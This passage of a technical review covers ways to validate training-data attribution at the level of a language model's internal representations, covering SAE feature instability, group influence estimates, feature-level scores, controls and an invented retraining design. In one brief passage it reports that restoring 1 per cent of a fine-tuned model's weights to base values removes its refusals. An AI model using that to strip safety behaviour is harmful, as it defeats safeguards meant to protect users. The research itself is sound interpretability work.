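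Wang and Murfet calculated how each training sequence would affect the two coefficients and changed the data to make one solution less favourable. The sequences with the largest difference were nearly nested or had nearly equal counts. Retraining on the changed data shifted the proportion of models that learned each solution, as predicted. The prediction depends partly on the assumption that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the probability distribution in the theory. Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis with some support, which their results strengthen for small models and simple tasks.

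## Why tests built on example rankings cannot judge credit given to features

If two features are active in the same documents, one method can credit the first feature with making a model hostile, another can credit the second, and both can give every document the same score. A test that uses only document scores cannot show which method is right.

This argument is an inference from how the tests work, not a published finding. How far it holds depends on which features occur together in the training data.

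### What each test requires

Leave-one-out and removal tests need something the tester can delete from the training set. The LDS, which compares predictions with retraining results over random subsets, needs scores that add up to a prediction for each subset. Recall@N and the detection tasks need a list of correct answers. Tests that retrain the model also need an output function that means the same thing in every retrained model. The log-probability of "Canberra" meets this requirement, but the projection of a hidden state onto a fixed direction may not.

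The table checks these needs against the three meanings of "representation-level".

| What the test needs | (a) Representation as basis for comparison | (b) Representation as target | (c) Representation as unit of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit the tester can delete | Yes, a document | Yes, a document | No. The nearest substitute is every document in which the feature is active |
| Scores that add over a subset | The tester can add them, although similarity scores are not derived as effects | Yes, as an approximation, as for any influence function | No. Feature credits give no prediction for a set of documents without a conversion rule |
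| A known list of right answers | Yes, for planted facts or examples | Only if someone plants the concept in the data | No. Two SAEs for the same model can have different features |
| An output read the same way after retraining | Yes | Not always. A concept can move to another direction, and one head can take over from another | Yes for the model's ordinary output, but the features may have changed |

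The tests fit methods under (a) about as well as they fit influence functions, and they can detect wrong scores. Methods under (b) also rank documents, but their target is hard to measure after retraining. Only methods under (c) produce results that a ranking of documents cannot express. A method that scores components without using training examples, such as the one by Arora and colleagues, produces no result about documents for these tests to check.

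### Two explanations with the same document scores

This example has four documents and three features. Feature A is active on conspiracy theories, B on insults and C on advice about weapons. The number 1 means the feature is active in the document.

| Document | A | B | C | Score if the credits are (2, 0, 1) | Score if the credits are (0, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
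| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each document's score is the sum of the credits of its active features. The credits (2, 0, 1) mean that conspiracy theories made the model hostile and insults had no effect. The credits (0, 2, 1) mean the reverse. Both sets of credits give the four documents the same scores, (2, 2, 1, 1).

A removal test would delete documents 1 and 2 first under either explanation. Both explanations also have the same LDS, whatever the retrained models do, because both predict 4 for the subset of documents 1 and 2, 2 for documents 3 and 4, and 3 for every mixed pair. Their Recall@N would also be the same for any list of correct documents. Even a test that compared the exact scores with the effects of retraining could not distinguish the two explanations.

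In matrix form, the document scores are τ = Ac, where A is the table of activations and c is the list of credits. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 0) to the credits changes the explanation but not the scores. Such changes always exist when there are more features than documents. The SAE used by Habibi and colleagues has 12,288 features, and their dataset has 200 training pairs, so under this scoring rule at least 12,088 independent changes to the credits would leave every score unchanged.

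Habibi and colleagues narrowed these down to 75 features, fewer than the number of pairs. But many different sets of 75 numbers, one per feature, could give a pair the same single score, so a removal test on the single scores would not check whether the method divided the effect correctly among the features.

The ambiguity disappears if some documents contain one feature without the other. If a fifth document contained a conspiracy theory but no insults, its score would be 2 under the first explanation and 0 under the second, and a tester could delete it and retrain to see which score is closer to the measured effect. Tests on documents can therefore help to choose between features that sometimes occur apart. A large pretraining corpus has far more documents than an SAE has features, so features that are active in exactly the same documents should be less common there. Features that nearly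 always occur together remain a problem, because the effects of the few documents that separate them may be too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs.

Converting document scores into feature credits doesn't recover the missing information. Adding up document scores by feature, as Kowal and colleagues do, gives credits of (4, 4, 2) here. A and B would tie whatever the document scores were, because they are active in the same documents.

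### Retraining can move a concept to another direction

To check a prediction from Concept Influence or a similar method under (b), a tester has to find the same concept in the retrained model.

For example, if a concept lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto it. A retrained model might compute the same thing with every vector turned by 90 degrees. The hidden state would then be (−1, 2) and the concept's direction (−0.8, 0.6), so the projection would still be 2. But projecting the new hidden state onto the old direction gives 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1. A tester who kept using the old direction would report that the concept had halved, although the model's behaviour had not changed.

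Language models allow this freedom because their output depends on a product of two vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, write the probability of token y after text x as

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)ᵀ g(y)),

where f(x) is the representation of the text and g(y) is a vector for the token. If we multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix and every g(y) by the inverse of its transpose, the products stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. Earlier work had shown that, when the vectors of two models with identical outputs span spaces of the same size, one model's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. If f(x) = M f̃(x), then

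v · f(x) = (Mᵀv) · f̃(x),

so a concept that lies along v in the first model lies along Mᵀv in the second. Marconato and colleagues extend the analysis to models with vectors of different lengths. They prove that, under certain conditions, a linear property such as the ability to read a concept with a linear probe holds either in all models with the same outputs or in none of them.

The theorem shows only that a concept can move, and it assumes identical outputs, which retrained models don't have. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that differed only in their random seeds. During training, the models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, though the smaller models never completed that last step. Predictions also differed more for rare words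 and content words than for frequent words and function words. So even an ordinary output function varies between runs, and a fixed direction adds a second source of error.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives direct evidence that the second error can be large. Probes fitted to one model performed no better than chance on models trained from other seeds, in all six pairs. They also fell to near chance on the same model within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still present, because an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between the two sets of hidden states restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. Fitting the map required no labels. A tester who retrained with a new seed on unchanged data and kept the old probe might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had lost the concept.

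Directions survive some kinds of further training much better. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for unsafe prompts to base models, then applied them to distilled and instruction-tuned successors of those models. Accuracy stayed about the same in all four model families, although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Under distillation, directions built from 38 sets of unrelated labels rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the hidden states, whose cosine similarity with the base model's was 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation.

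Unlike models trained from different seeds, the successors share much that they inherit from the base model. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results, and it makes fixed directions safer for fine-tuning experiments than for pretraining. But stable accuracy is not enough for Concept Influence, which predicts the size of a projection, because a classifier only has to put each prompt on the correct side of a boundary. If the average safe and unsafe prompts stay the same distance apart, a rotation of 17 to 35 degrees reduces the distance measured along the old direction by 4 to 18 per cent. Deleting a few documents could easily have a smaller effect than that.

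One model may also have several directions that serve the same purpose. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained steering vectors to make a model treat an invented codename as a known function, such as division by four. Steering vectors change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. Five training runs for the same function produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. Low similarity between the directions found before and after retraining therefore does not show that the concept changed.

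Components raise a similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that attention heads took over from one another even when the seed was fixed. With a new seed, the original component may have no counterpart. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a study of GPT-2 models with different random starting parameters, which found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal across the models.

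### Features can differ even when the model stays the same

For feature credit, the difficulty starts before any retraining, because training the SAE is itself random. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order and changed only the SAEs' random starting weights.

Features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

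*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) later used the same matching algorithm and threshold for a much smaller SAE, which describes whole sentences with only 15 features.

| Model | Features in each SAE | Shared between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,000 | 42% |
| ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3%, average of ten comparisons |

The rows differ in more than the number of features, but Paulo and Belrose varied that number on a single model and found less overlap in larger SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, and older designs that penalise the total activation were more stable than designs that keep a fixed number of features active. Instability is therefore not inevitable, but it is worst in the large SAEs that give the most detailed credit.

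Training more SAEs doesn't quickly produce a complete list of features. With nine SAEs for Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of each one's features had no match in any of the other eight. Features without a match were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. If such citations had influenced a reply, credit could go to a precise feature in one SAE that the other SAE lacked.

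This is why features, unlike documents, have no list of right answers. Two methods that credit different features may both be describing the same influence. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) supports this possibility. It found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared with a new seed, but that together they occupied regions of the hidden-state space that did reappear. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had also found that SAEs with different seeds had similar feature spaces but not the same features.

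Suppose the part of a hidden state that affects an output is (3, 4). An SAE with features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) has activations of 3 and 4. Another SAE, with features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), has activations of 5 and 0. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the first divides the credit between two features and the second gives it all to one. The vector's length is 5 in both cases, so credit to the whole region could be stable even when credit to individual features isn't. Credit to the region would also be less informative, because the region may cover several concepts.

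### Deleting every document that shares a feature

A defender of feature credit can reply that a feature corresponds to a group of training documents, those in which it is active. A tester can delete the group, retrain the model and compare the change in the model's output with the feature's credit. Kowal and colleagues did something close to this when they removed the documents belonging to their top features. The test can use an ordinary output measure, such as a judge's rating of the replies, so it still works if retraining changes a concept's direction. It also doesn't need a list of correct features.

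The value of a test built on example rankings depends partly on whether example scores can predict the effect of deleting a whole group. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), using logistic regression on five datasets. They built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples. Some groups had similar values for one input variable, some were clusters of similar inputs or gradients, and others combined examples with high influence on the same test point. The summed influence scores ranked the groups well, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects.

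The predicted sizes were much less accurate and usually too small. Koh and colleagues explain the error in the special case where every deleted example is a copy of the same one. To a close approximation,

actual effect ≈ predicted effect / (1 − s),

where s is the group's share of the curvature in the direction of that example. The four-number model fits this formula exactly. Removing the 3 and the 10 takes away half of the curvature, so the prediction of −1.25 becomes −1.25 / (1 − 0.5) = −2.5, which is the true change.

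The correction can also reverse a ranking. A group with a predicted effect of 1.0 and a share of 0.1 has a corrected effect of about 1.1, while a group with a predicted effect of 0.8 and a share of 0.5 has a corrected effect of 1.6. Koh and colleagues note that the correction is large when few of the remaining examples lie in the same direction as the deleted ones. Deleting every document that activates a rare feature could create this situation, so the high correlations they reported may not carry over to feature groups. They also constructed artificial data on which the predicted and corrected effects had opposite signs, and they left neural networks as an open question.

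Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, took up that question with groups of very similar examples. They compared predictions with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. Ordinary influence functions did well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but their rank correlation was close to zero in the harder cases. Heo and colleagues added a term for the interactions between examples:

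change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u.

Here u is the sum, before division by N, of the parameter shifts that the influence function predicts for the group's members. H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output function. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second depends on every pair of examples and grows when their shifts point the same way.

The extra term gave the highest correlation in all six cases, improving it by up to 0.67. Heo and colleagues don't call their test LDS because the prediction is no longer a sum of example scores, but the comparison works the same way. A retraining test therefore needs a prediction for each group, but that prediction doesn't have to be a sum of scores.

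The term does not correct every error. In the four-number model, the output is the parameter itself, so H_f is zero and the prediction stays at −1.25. The error in this prediction comes from the predicted parameter shift, which Heo and colleagues do not change.

Even an accurate total can leave out how much the scores within a group differ. Two examples with scores of 5 and −5 have the same sum as two with scores of 0.1 and −0.1. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measure this spread as half the variance of the scores, which is 12.5 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second. In all three models they tested, groups with a higher value tended to have larger prediction errors.

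They then split each group into clusters of examples with similar predicted effects on the parameters. The clusters' contributions add up to the group's original score. In one random tenth of the MNIST training data, two clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several digits, and the cosine similarity between their effects across the ten digits was −0.46. Over 100 such groups the median was −0.03, so the two parts of a group usually had unrelated effects. The examples grouped under a feature could be just as mixed. If half of the documents about conspiracy theories promote them and the other half debunk them, the feature's total credit may be close to zero even though both halves strongly affect the model.

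Giving each cluster its own weight also improved the predictions. When Choi and colleagues removed 30 per cent of an image classifier's training data, R², which measures how closely the predicted values match the reference values, was 0.945 with separate weights and 0.891 with a single weight for the whole group. However, the reference values came from re-optimising the trained model with penalties for large changes in its outputs and parameters, not from retraining it from scratch. The removed groups were also random, so the experiments don't show how well the method predicts the effect of deleting documents that share a feature.

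### What overlapping groups leave unresolved

Choi and colleagues divide a group into clusters that share no members, so each example counts once, but the groups defined by features overlap. In the four-document example, features A and B define the same group, so deleting it gives one measurement for two features. A better influence estimate wouldn't help, because even the exact effect of the deletion is consistent with crediting either feature.

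Partial overlap causes a related problem, because two features can be credited for the same effect. Suppose feature A is active in documents 1, 2 and 3, and feature B in documents 2, 3 and 4. Deleting either group lowers a hostility score by 6, and deleting all four documents also lowers it by 6. Together, the two features appear to deserve 12 points of credit for a total effect of 6. The whole effect might come from documents 2 and 3, where both features are active, perhaps because the model learns hostility only from the combination, or because those documents share a third property that neither feature describes.

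A tester could separately delete the documents with only A, those with only B, and those with both. But with ten features there are up to 1,023 combinations, and many may contain too few documents for deleting them to have a measurable effect. Real documents also activate far more than ten features. In the SAE that Habibi and colleagues use, 40 features are active per token, so a document of 500 tokens has 20,000 activations spread over 12,288 features. Almost every document would be in at least one feature's group, and a common feature's group could include most of the training set. The tester therefore needs a threshold for how strongly a feature must be active, and changing the threshold changes the group and possibly the result.

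A group of examples can also seem important just because it is large. In one of Koh and colleagues' applications, users had written rules that automatically labelled examples, and each rule's group contained the examples it had labelled. Rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but rules with more accurate labels did not. A fair test of a feature therefore needs a control group of the same size. Testing each of 12,288 features separately, with five training runs per feature, would also require training 61,440 models.

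Deleting documents also differs from deleting a feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that the texts that activate a feature do not show what it contributes to the model's computation. To measure that contribution, they set one feature to zero while the model processed a text and left everything else unchanged. They chose features whose weights suggested they promoted particular output tokens, and paired each with another feature of similar size that was active at the same position. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the chosen feature changed the score of its token more than removing the other feature did.

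This intervention can separate features A and B even if they are always active in the same documents, because the tester can switch off one and keep the other. But it involves no training data, so it shows how much the finished model relies on a feature without showing which documents the model learned to use it from. Deleting documents shows how the data changed the model's behaviour, but not whether the change went through the feature. Crediting a feature with carrying the influence of training data makes both claims, and neither intervention tests both on its own.

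## What a test of representation-level attribution needs

Suppose an attribution method reports that flattering replies in the training data strengthened a model's flattery feature, and that this feature now makes the model flatter its users. A tester can check the link from data to feature by changing the data and retraining. Checking the link from feature to replies means changing the feature inside a finished model. If both links are roughly linear, their effects multiply:

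effect of the data through the feature ≈ (change in the feature when the data change) × (change in behaviour per unit of the feature).

For example, removing the flattering replies might lower the feature's average activation by 2, while each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a flattering reply. The feature then accounts for a drop of about 1.0 in the log-odds. If the log-odds fall by 1.5 after retraining, about a third of the data's effect did not go through the feature.

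Testing both links requires a feature the tester can recognise in every retrained model, a controlled change to the data, separate measurements of the feature and the behaviour, controls, and an intervention inside the model.

### Recognising the same feature in every model

Retraining can move a concept to another direction, so the tester needs a way to read the same concept from every model. The easiest way is to start every run from the same base model. The tester fits a direction for a concept, such as flattery, on the base model, keeps it fixed, and projects the hidden states of each fine-tuned model onto it. Fine-tuning can still rotate the concept, so the tester should check that the projection separates flattering texts from neutral ones as well as it did in the base model. This approach avoids matching directions between models, but it works only for studying fine-tuning and only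 for concepts that the base model already represents.

If the models don't share a base, the tester can match features by their responses to the same texts. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares models that are supposed to have forgotten some data with models retrained without it. It uses PCA to split each model's representation into components. Each component has a direction, which is specific to one model, and a list of responses to the test inputs, which researchers can compare between models. The study clusters features across groups of models, then removes or adds responses in each model. It also warns that comparing representations two models at a time can mislead, because retraining gives different results from run to run.

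Matching fails when a feature has no counterpart, as often happens with SAEs trained from different seeds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that similar performance does not mean two SAEs have the same features. In its experiments, an SAE trained on a tenth of the baseline's data budget scored 0.797 on a probing test, against 0.805 for the baseline. A tester who drops unmatched features examines only the most stable ones, and should report how many they dropped.

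### Models with built-in units

Developers can avoid matching by naming the units before training starts. Madsen and colleagues did this for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their annotation system, Atlas, labels passages of training text with concepts from a library of more than 33,000. Between the transformer and the output layer, a concept module rewrites the hidden state as

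h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of learned vectors, one for each named concept. The term u is a similar sum over a larger set of unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score of every candidate token splits exactly into contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Each training run learns different vectors, but the concept names and the method of splitting the score stay the same, so a tester can directly compare a named concept across runs.

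The concept names can be wrong even when the split is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. A tester would still have to match the unnamed concepts across runs, because no labels link them.

The labels could also distort a retraining test. Steerling learns to detect a concept from labelled passages, so deleting those passages may just make it worse at detecting the concept. A lower activation would then look like a weaker concept. To tell worse detection from a weaker concept, the tester would have to measure detection separately on labelled text that no model trained on.

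Steerling's data attribution retrieves training passages whose embeddings resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not causation, so it doesn't show which data shaped a concept. Retraining the full model many times would be impractical because it was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, but a tester could retrain the much smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with the same concept library.

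PRISM, Ley and colleagues' prototype model, has prototypes inside the prediction pathway, but they are labeled only after training. Its largest version has 16,384 prototypes, with at most 32 active at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote each prototype's label from the training contexts nearest to it and the tokens it promotes. The prototypes start as random vectors, and a prototype in one run need not correspond to the prototype with the same number in another, so a retraining test would still have to match prototypes across runs.

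PRISM's predictions depend mostly on its prototypes. In a 124-million-parameter version trained on children's stories, removing the prototypes raised the loss by 8.08, while removing the remainder raised it by 0.64. Ley and colleagues compared PRISM's rankings of training sequences with those of EK-FAC, which they used as a reference and not as the ground truth. They call for retraining studies, but point out that retraining could also change the earlier layers, which determine the prototypes that become active.

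### Changing the data by degrees

The simplest data intervention removes a whole group of training examples, as in *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators. Its groups, such as artistic styles, do not overlap, unlike the groups that features define.

Removing all the examples, however, gives only one comparison. Suppose that removing 400 flattering examples lowers the flattery reading by 1.8. The method might have predicted that each example contributes equally, but the first 100 may cause most of the change, with the rest repeating them. To find out, the tester must also train with some of the examples left in. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) varies training data in this way. It trains small models on SCAN, a dataset of artificial commands, with coverage of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 per cent, and measures the angles between the models' representations of basic concepts. The angles changed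 with coverage, but also with the size of the hidden state, so a tester must keep the model's size fixed while changing the data.

The rest of the data should also stay as similar as possible. Deleting the flattering examples would shrink the dataset and remove whatever topics they covered, so it is better to replace each flattering reply with a plain reply of similar length to the same prompt. Length matters because document length alone could change which examples ranked first in CATT, the benchmark of planted facts.

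Using several doses would also help to test susceptibilities, which predict how a component responds to a very small shift in the data. Larger doses would show where that linear prediction fails. Deleting and duplicating examples, as Chen and colleagues did for induction heads, checks the effect in both directions.

### Measuring the feature separately from the behaviour

A single influence score can hide whether training changed the feature or the output. For the SAE feature that responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, Habibi and colleagues split each training pair's estimated effect into a change in the feature's activation and a change in the log-probability of refusing. Harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers changed the activation about equally, but the harmful pairs had greater overall influence because they shifted the log-probability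 more strongly towards refusal. Someone who saw only the combined score might wrongly conclude that the harmful pairs had activated the feature more.

The LDS has a natural counterpart for features. For feature k and each altered dataset j, let Δₖ(j) be the measured change in the feature's average reading on a fixed set of test texts, averaged over several retrained models. Let Pₖ(j) be the change that the attribution method predicted before the retraining. The feature-level score is

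Fₖ = correlation over j of Pₖ(j) and Δₖ(j).

The tester calculates Fₖ for each feature and can then average over features. A method that targets a concept can predict Pₖ(j) from its scores for the examples the tester removes and adds. The test applies to a method that credits features only if the method can predict how much each change in the data would move each feature.

The prediction does not have to be a sum of example scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows how much a sum can lose when groups of data interact. On a task with twelve groups, its model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.164 with the retraining results, while sums of individual scores from the same model reached 0.031. Both correlations are low, but summing discarded most of what the model had learned. Like the LDS, the feature-level score does not measure the size of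 the effects, so a tester also needs an error measure, such as those the paper uses.

No published study appears to have used this score for language models. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) comes fairly close, using vision models that recognise individual animals. It removes all images of one animal, refits a probe for a biological concept, and measures the change in how well the probe detects the concept. Because it refits only the probe and leaves the vision model unchanged, the result shows how the probe depends on the images, not how the images shaped the model's representation.

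### How many seeds the score needs

Noise lowers the feature-level score, as it does the LDS. *Datamodels* (2022) reduces the noise by averaging 100 models for each subset, but few language model researchers would have enough compute to do this. Park and colleagues usually averaged five models, and found lower LDS values when they used only one.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how to correct the score instead. If λ is the variance between runs on the same data divided by the variance between datasets, and R is the number of runs per dataset, then

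observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

They estimate the noise from the differences between runs on the same data, then subtract its contribution from the variance of the averages. This requires at least two runs per dataset. The table shows their median λ for three models and, calculated from the formula, how much of the true correlation would remain without the correction.

| Model and data | λ | Remaining with 2 runs | Remaining with 5 runs |
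|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 61% | 77% |
| BERT, question–answer pairs | 0.19 | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 91% | 96% |

With the correction, two runs per subset were enough to estimate the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings. The formula applies to any number read from a model, so it should also work for feature readings. However, these values of λ describe ordinary outputs. A feature could vary more or less between runs, so the tester would have to measure its λ.

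### Controls that rule out other explanations

Almost any large change to a model or its data has some effect, so a tester needs to compare an intervention with random changes of the same size. This means replacing the same number of randomly chosen examples for a data intervention, and moving the hidden state the same distance in random directions for an intervention inside the model.

Random controls are not enough. Li and Subramani (2026) found this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, on five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10 per cent of components by estimated effect. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

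They then switched off each circuit. For most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than switching off a random set with the same number and types of components. But switching off another task's circuit often lowered accuracy just as much.

In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that also belongs to its task's circuit. The specificity gap is the extra drop in accuracy from switching off a task's own circuit instead of another task's. EAP-IG and RelP estimate a component's effect from gradients or similar signals.

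| Components in the circuit | Method | Reuse | Specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Large components thus recurred across examples but were not specific to a task, while neurons were specific but rarely recurred. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

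A test of feature credit therefore needs to compare the credited feature with other candidate features as well as with random directions. If weakening the hostility feature reduces flattery as much as weakening the flattery feature does, neither should get special credit for flattery.

The choice of method also affected which circuit Li and Subramani found. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A tester should therefore check a conclusion with more than one method for scoring components.

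### Checking that the feature causes the behaviour

An ablation test changes part of a model's computation and measures the effect on the output. Li and Subramani set the chosen activations to zero. Arora and colleagues replace them with activations from a second prompt that calls for a different answer. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, learns which components to leave unchanged so that the model keeps its original answer.

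Each component has a score s, which starts at zero. At every training step, the method picks a random number k of components to keep and gives each component a weight σ(s + c). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the method chooses c so that the weights add up to k. A component with weight 0.8 gets 80 per cent of its own activation and 20 per cent of the activation from the second prompt. The method then adjusts the scores to favour the original answer. Because k varies, the result is a single ranking that works for both small and large sets of components.

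To test the ranking, Arora and colleagues keep the top k components and replace the rest completely. They measure how much higher the model scores the original answer than the other answer, and call this difference L. The faithfulness of the kept components is

(L with the top k kept − L with none kept) / (L with all kept − L with none kept).

If L is 4 with every component kept, −1 with none and 3 with the top 1 per cent, the faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8.

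The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark plots faithfulness against the share of components kept and calculates the area under the curve. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method. A random ordering of components scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to reach 1 when the model keeps every component.

Matching L exactly at every size would give a score of about 1, so a score of 5.6 doesn't mean that the selected components reproduced the model's behaviour unusually well. The score is higher when the kept components favour the answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because the test has replaced components that counteract them. Arora and colleagues recognise that faithfulness can exceed 1, and add a second measure based on how often the model still favours the original answer. A test of feature credit should likewise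 measure how closely an ablation reproduces the expected change, as well as how large a change it causes.

They also applied the method to the weights that fine-tuning had changed. Restoring 1 per cent of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values in the base model removed its refusals while keeping its capabilities. This links the refusals to changes during fine-tuning, but it doesn't identify the training examples that caused those changes.

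Ley and colleagues used keywords to find 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and suppressed them while the model generated text. The average rating for such content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, while text quality barely changed. They describe suppression as effectively removing the impact of subsets of the data. The result supports the claim that these prototypes affect the model's output, but showing that suppression has the same effect as removing data would require comparing the suppressed model with one retrained without that data.

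Madsen and colleagues set two useful conditions for such interventions. The attribution should predict the change in the output beforehand, and the intervention should keep activations within the range that occurred in training, because an extreme change can have side effects. When they subtracted a concept about publishing from Steerling's output scores, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely because they pointed in the opposite direction to the concept.

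### An invented design with 50 training runs

The following design and all its numbers are invented to show how these requirements fit together. The tester fine-tunes one base model on 10,000 examples, including 400 with flattering replies, 400 with hostile replies and 400 with needless warnings. Each of these 1,200 planted examples has a counterpart with the same prompt and a plain reply.

In the full-dose dataset, all 1,200 planted examples are present. In each altered dataset, the tester keeps 0, 25 or 50 per cent of the examples for one concept, replaces the others with their counterparts, and leaves the other two concepts at full dose. A dose of 25 per cent thus keeps 100 of the 400 examples. With five seeds for each dataset, the number of training runs is

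3 concepts × 3 doses × 5 seeds + 5 full-dose runs = 50.

The five full-dose runs are the baseline for all three concepts. The tester fixes a direction for each concept on the base model and uses each attribution method to predict the change in all three readings for each of the nine altered datasets. The tester then trains the models and compares the results with the predictions. The table shows this comparison for the flattery reading and two methods. Method A attributes changes in the flattery reading to the flattering examples, and Method B attributes them to the hostile ones.

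| Concept reduced | Dose kept | Measured change | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0% | −1.8 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Flattery | 25% | −1.1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Flattery | 50% | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hostility | 0% | −0.1 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Hostility | 25% | 0.1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Hostility | 50% | 0.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Warnings | 0% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warnings | 25% | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Warnings | 50% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

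If the reading has a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard deviation of about 0.19. The three changes from reducing flattery therefore stand out from this variation, while the other six look like noise.

The feature-level score, computed with Pearson correlation, is 0.98 for Method A and −0.41 for Method B. Pearson correlation suits this design better than Spearman correlation, which would give Method A only 0.85 because it ranks the six small measured changes even though their order is probably random.

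A method can score 0.98 and still get the sizes of the changes wrong. Even a method that predicted −1 for all three flattery datasets and 0 for the rest would score 0.88, without predicting any effect of the dose. The tester should therefore also compare the predicted and measured sizes. Method A overestimates all three flattery changes. It also predicts that halving the dose of flattery examples will lower the reading by half as much as cutting the dose to zero, but the measured fraction is only a third.

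### Which results would support or refute the attribution

The tester also measures behaviour, using the log-odds that the model prefers a flattering reply to a plain one. Suppose the log-odds average 3.0 at full dose and 0.6 with no flattering examples, a difference of 2.4. In the full-dose models, the tester lowers the flattery reading by 1.8, which is how much lower it was in the models trained without flattering examples, and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

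A fall in the log-odds to 1.2 would reverse 1.8 of the 2.4, or three quarters of the data's effect. Moving the hidden state by the same distance along random directions or the hostility direction should change the log-odds much less. The tester can also raise the flattery reading by 1.8 in the models trained without flattering examples and see whether flattery returns. None of these tests requires further training.

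Other results would lead to different conclusions.

| Result | What it means for the attribution |
|---|---|
| The reading and the behaviour both fall with the dose. Lowering the reading reverses most of the behaviour, and the control directions do not. | It supports both links. |
| The reading and the behaviour both fall with the dose, but lowering the reading hardly changes the behaviour. | The data affected the feature, but the behaviour mostly took another route. |
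| The behaviour falls with the dose and the reading does not, although the direction still recognises flattery. | It counts against crediting this feature. |
| The reading falls just as much when the tester reduces another concept. | The direction does not isolate flattery. |
| The changes are no larger than the differences between seeds. | The test cannot decide. |

A design like this could also separate the two explanations in the earlier four-document example, because the tester can reduce each planted concept separately and change each direction separately.

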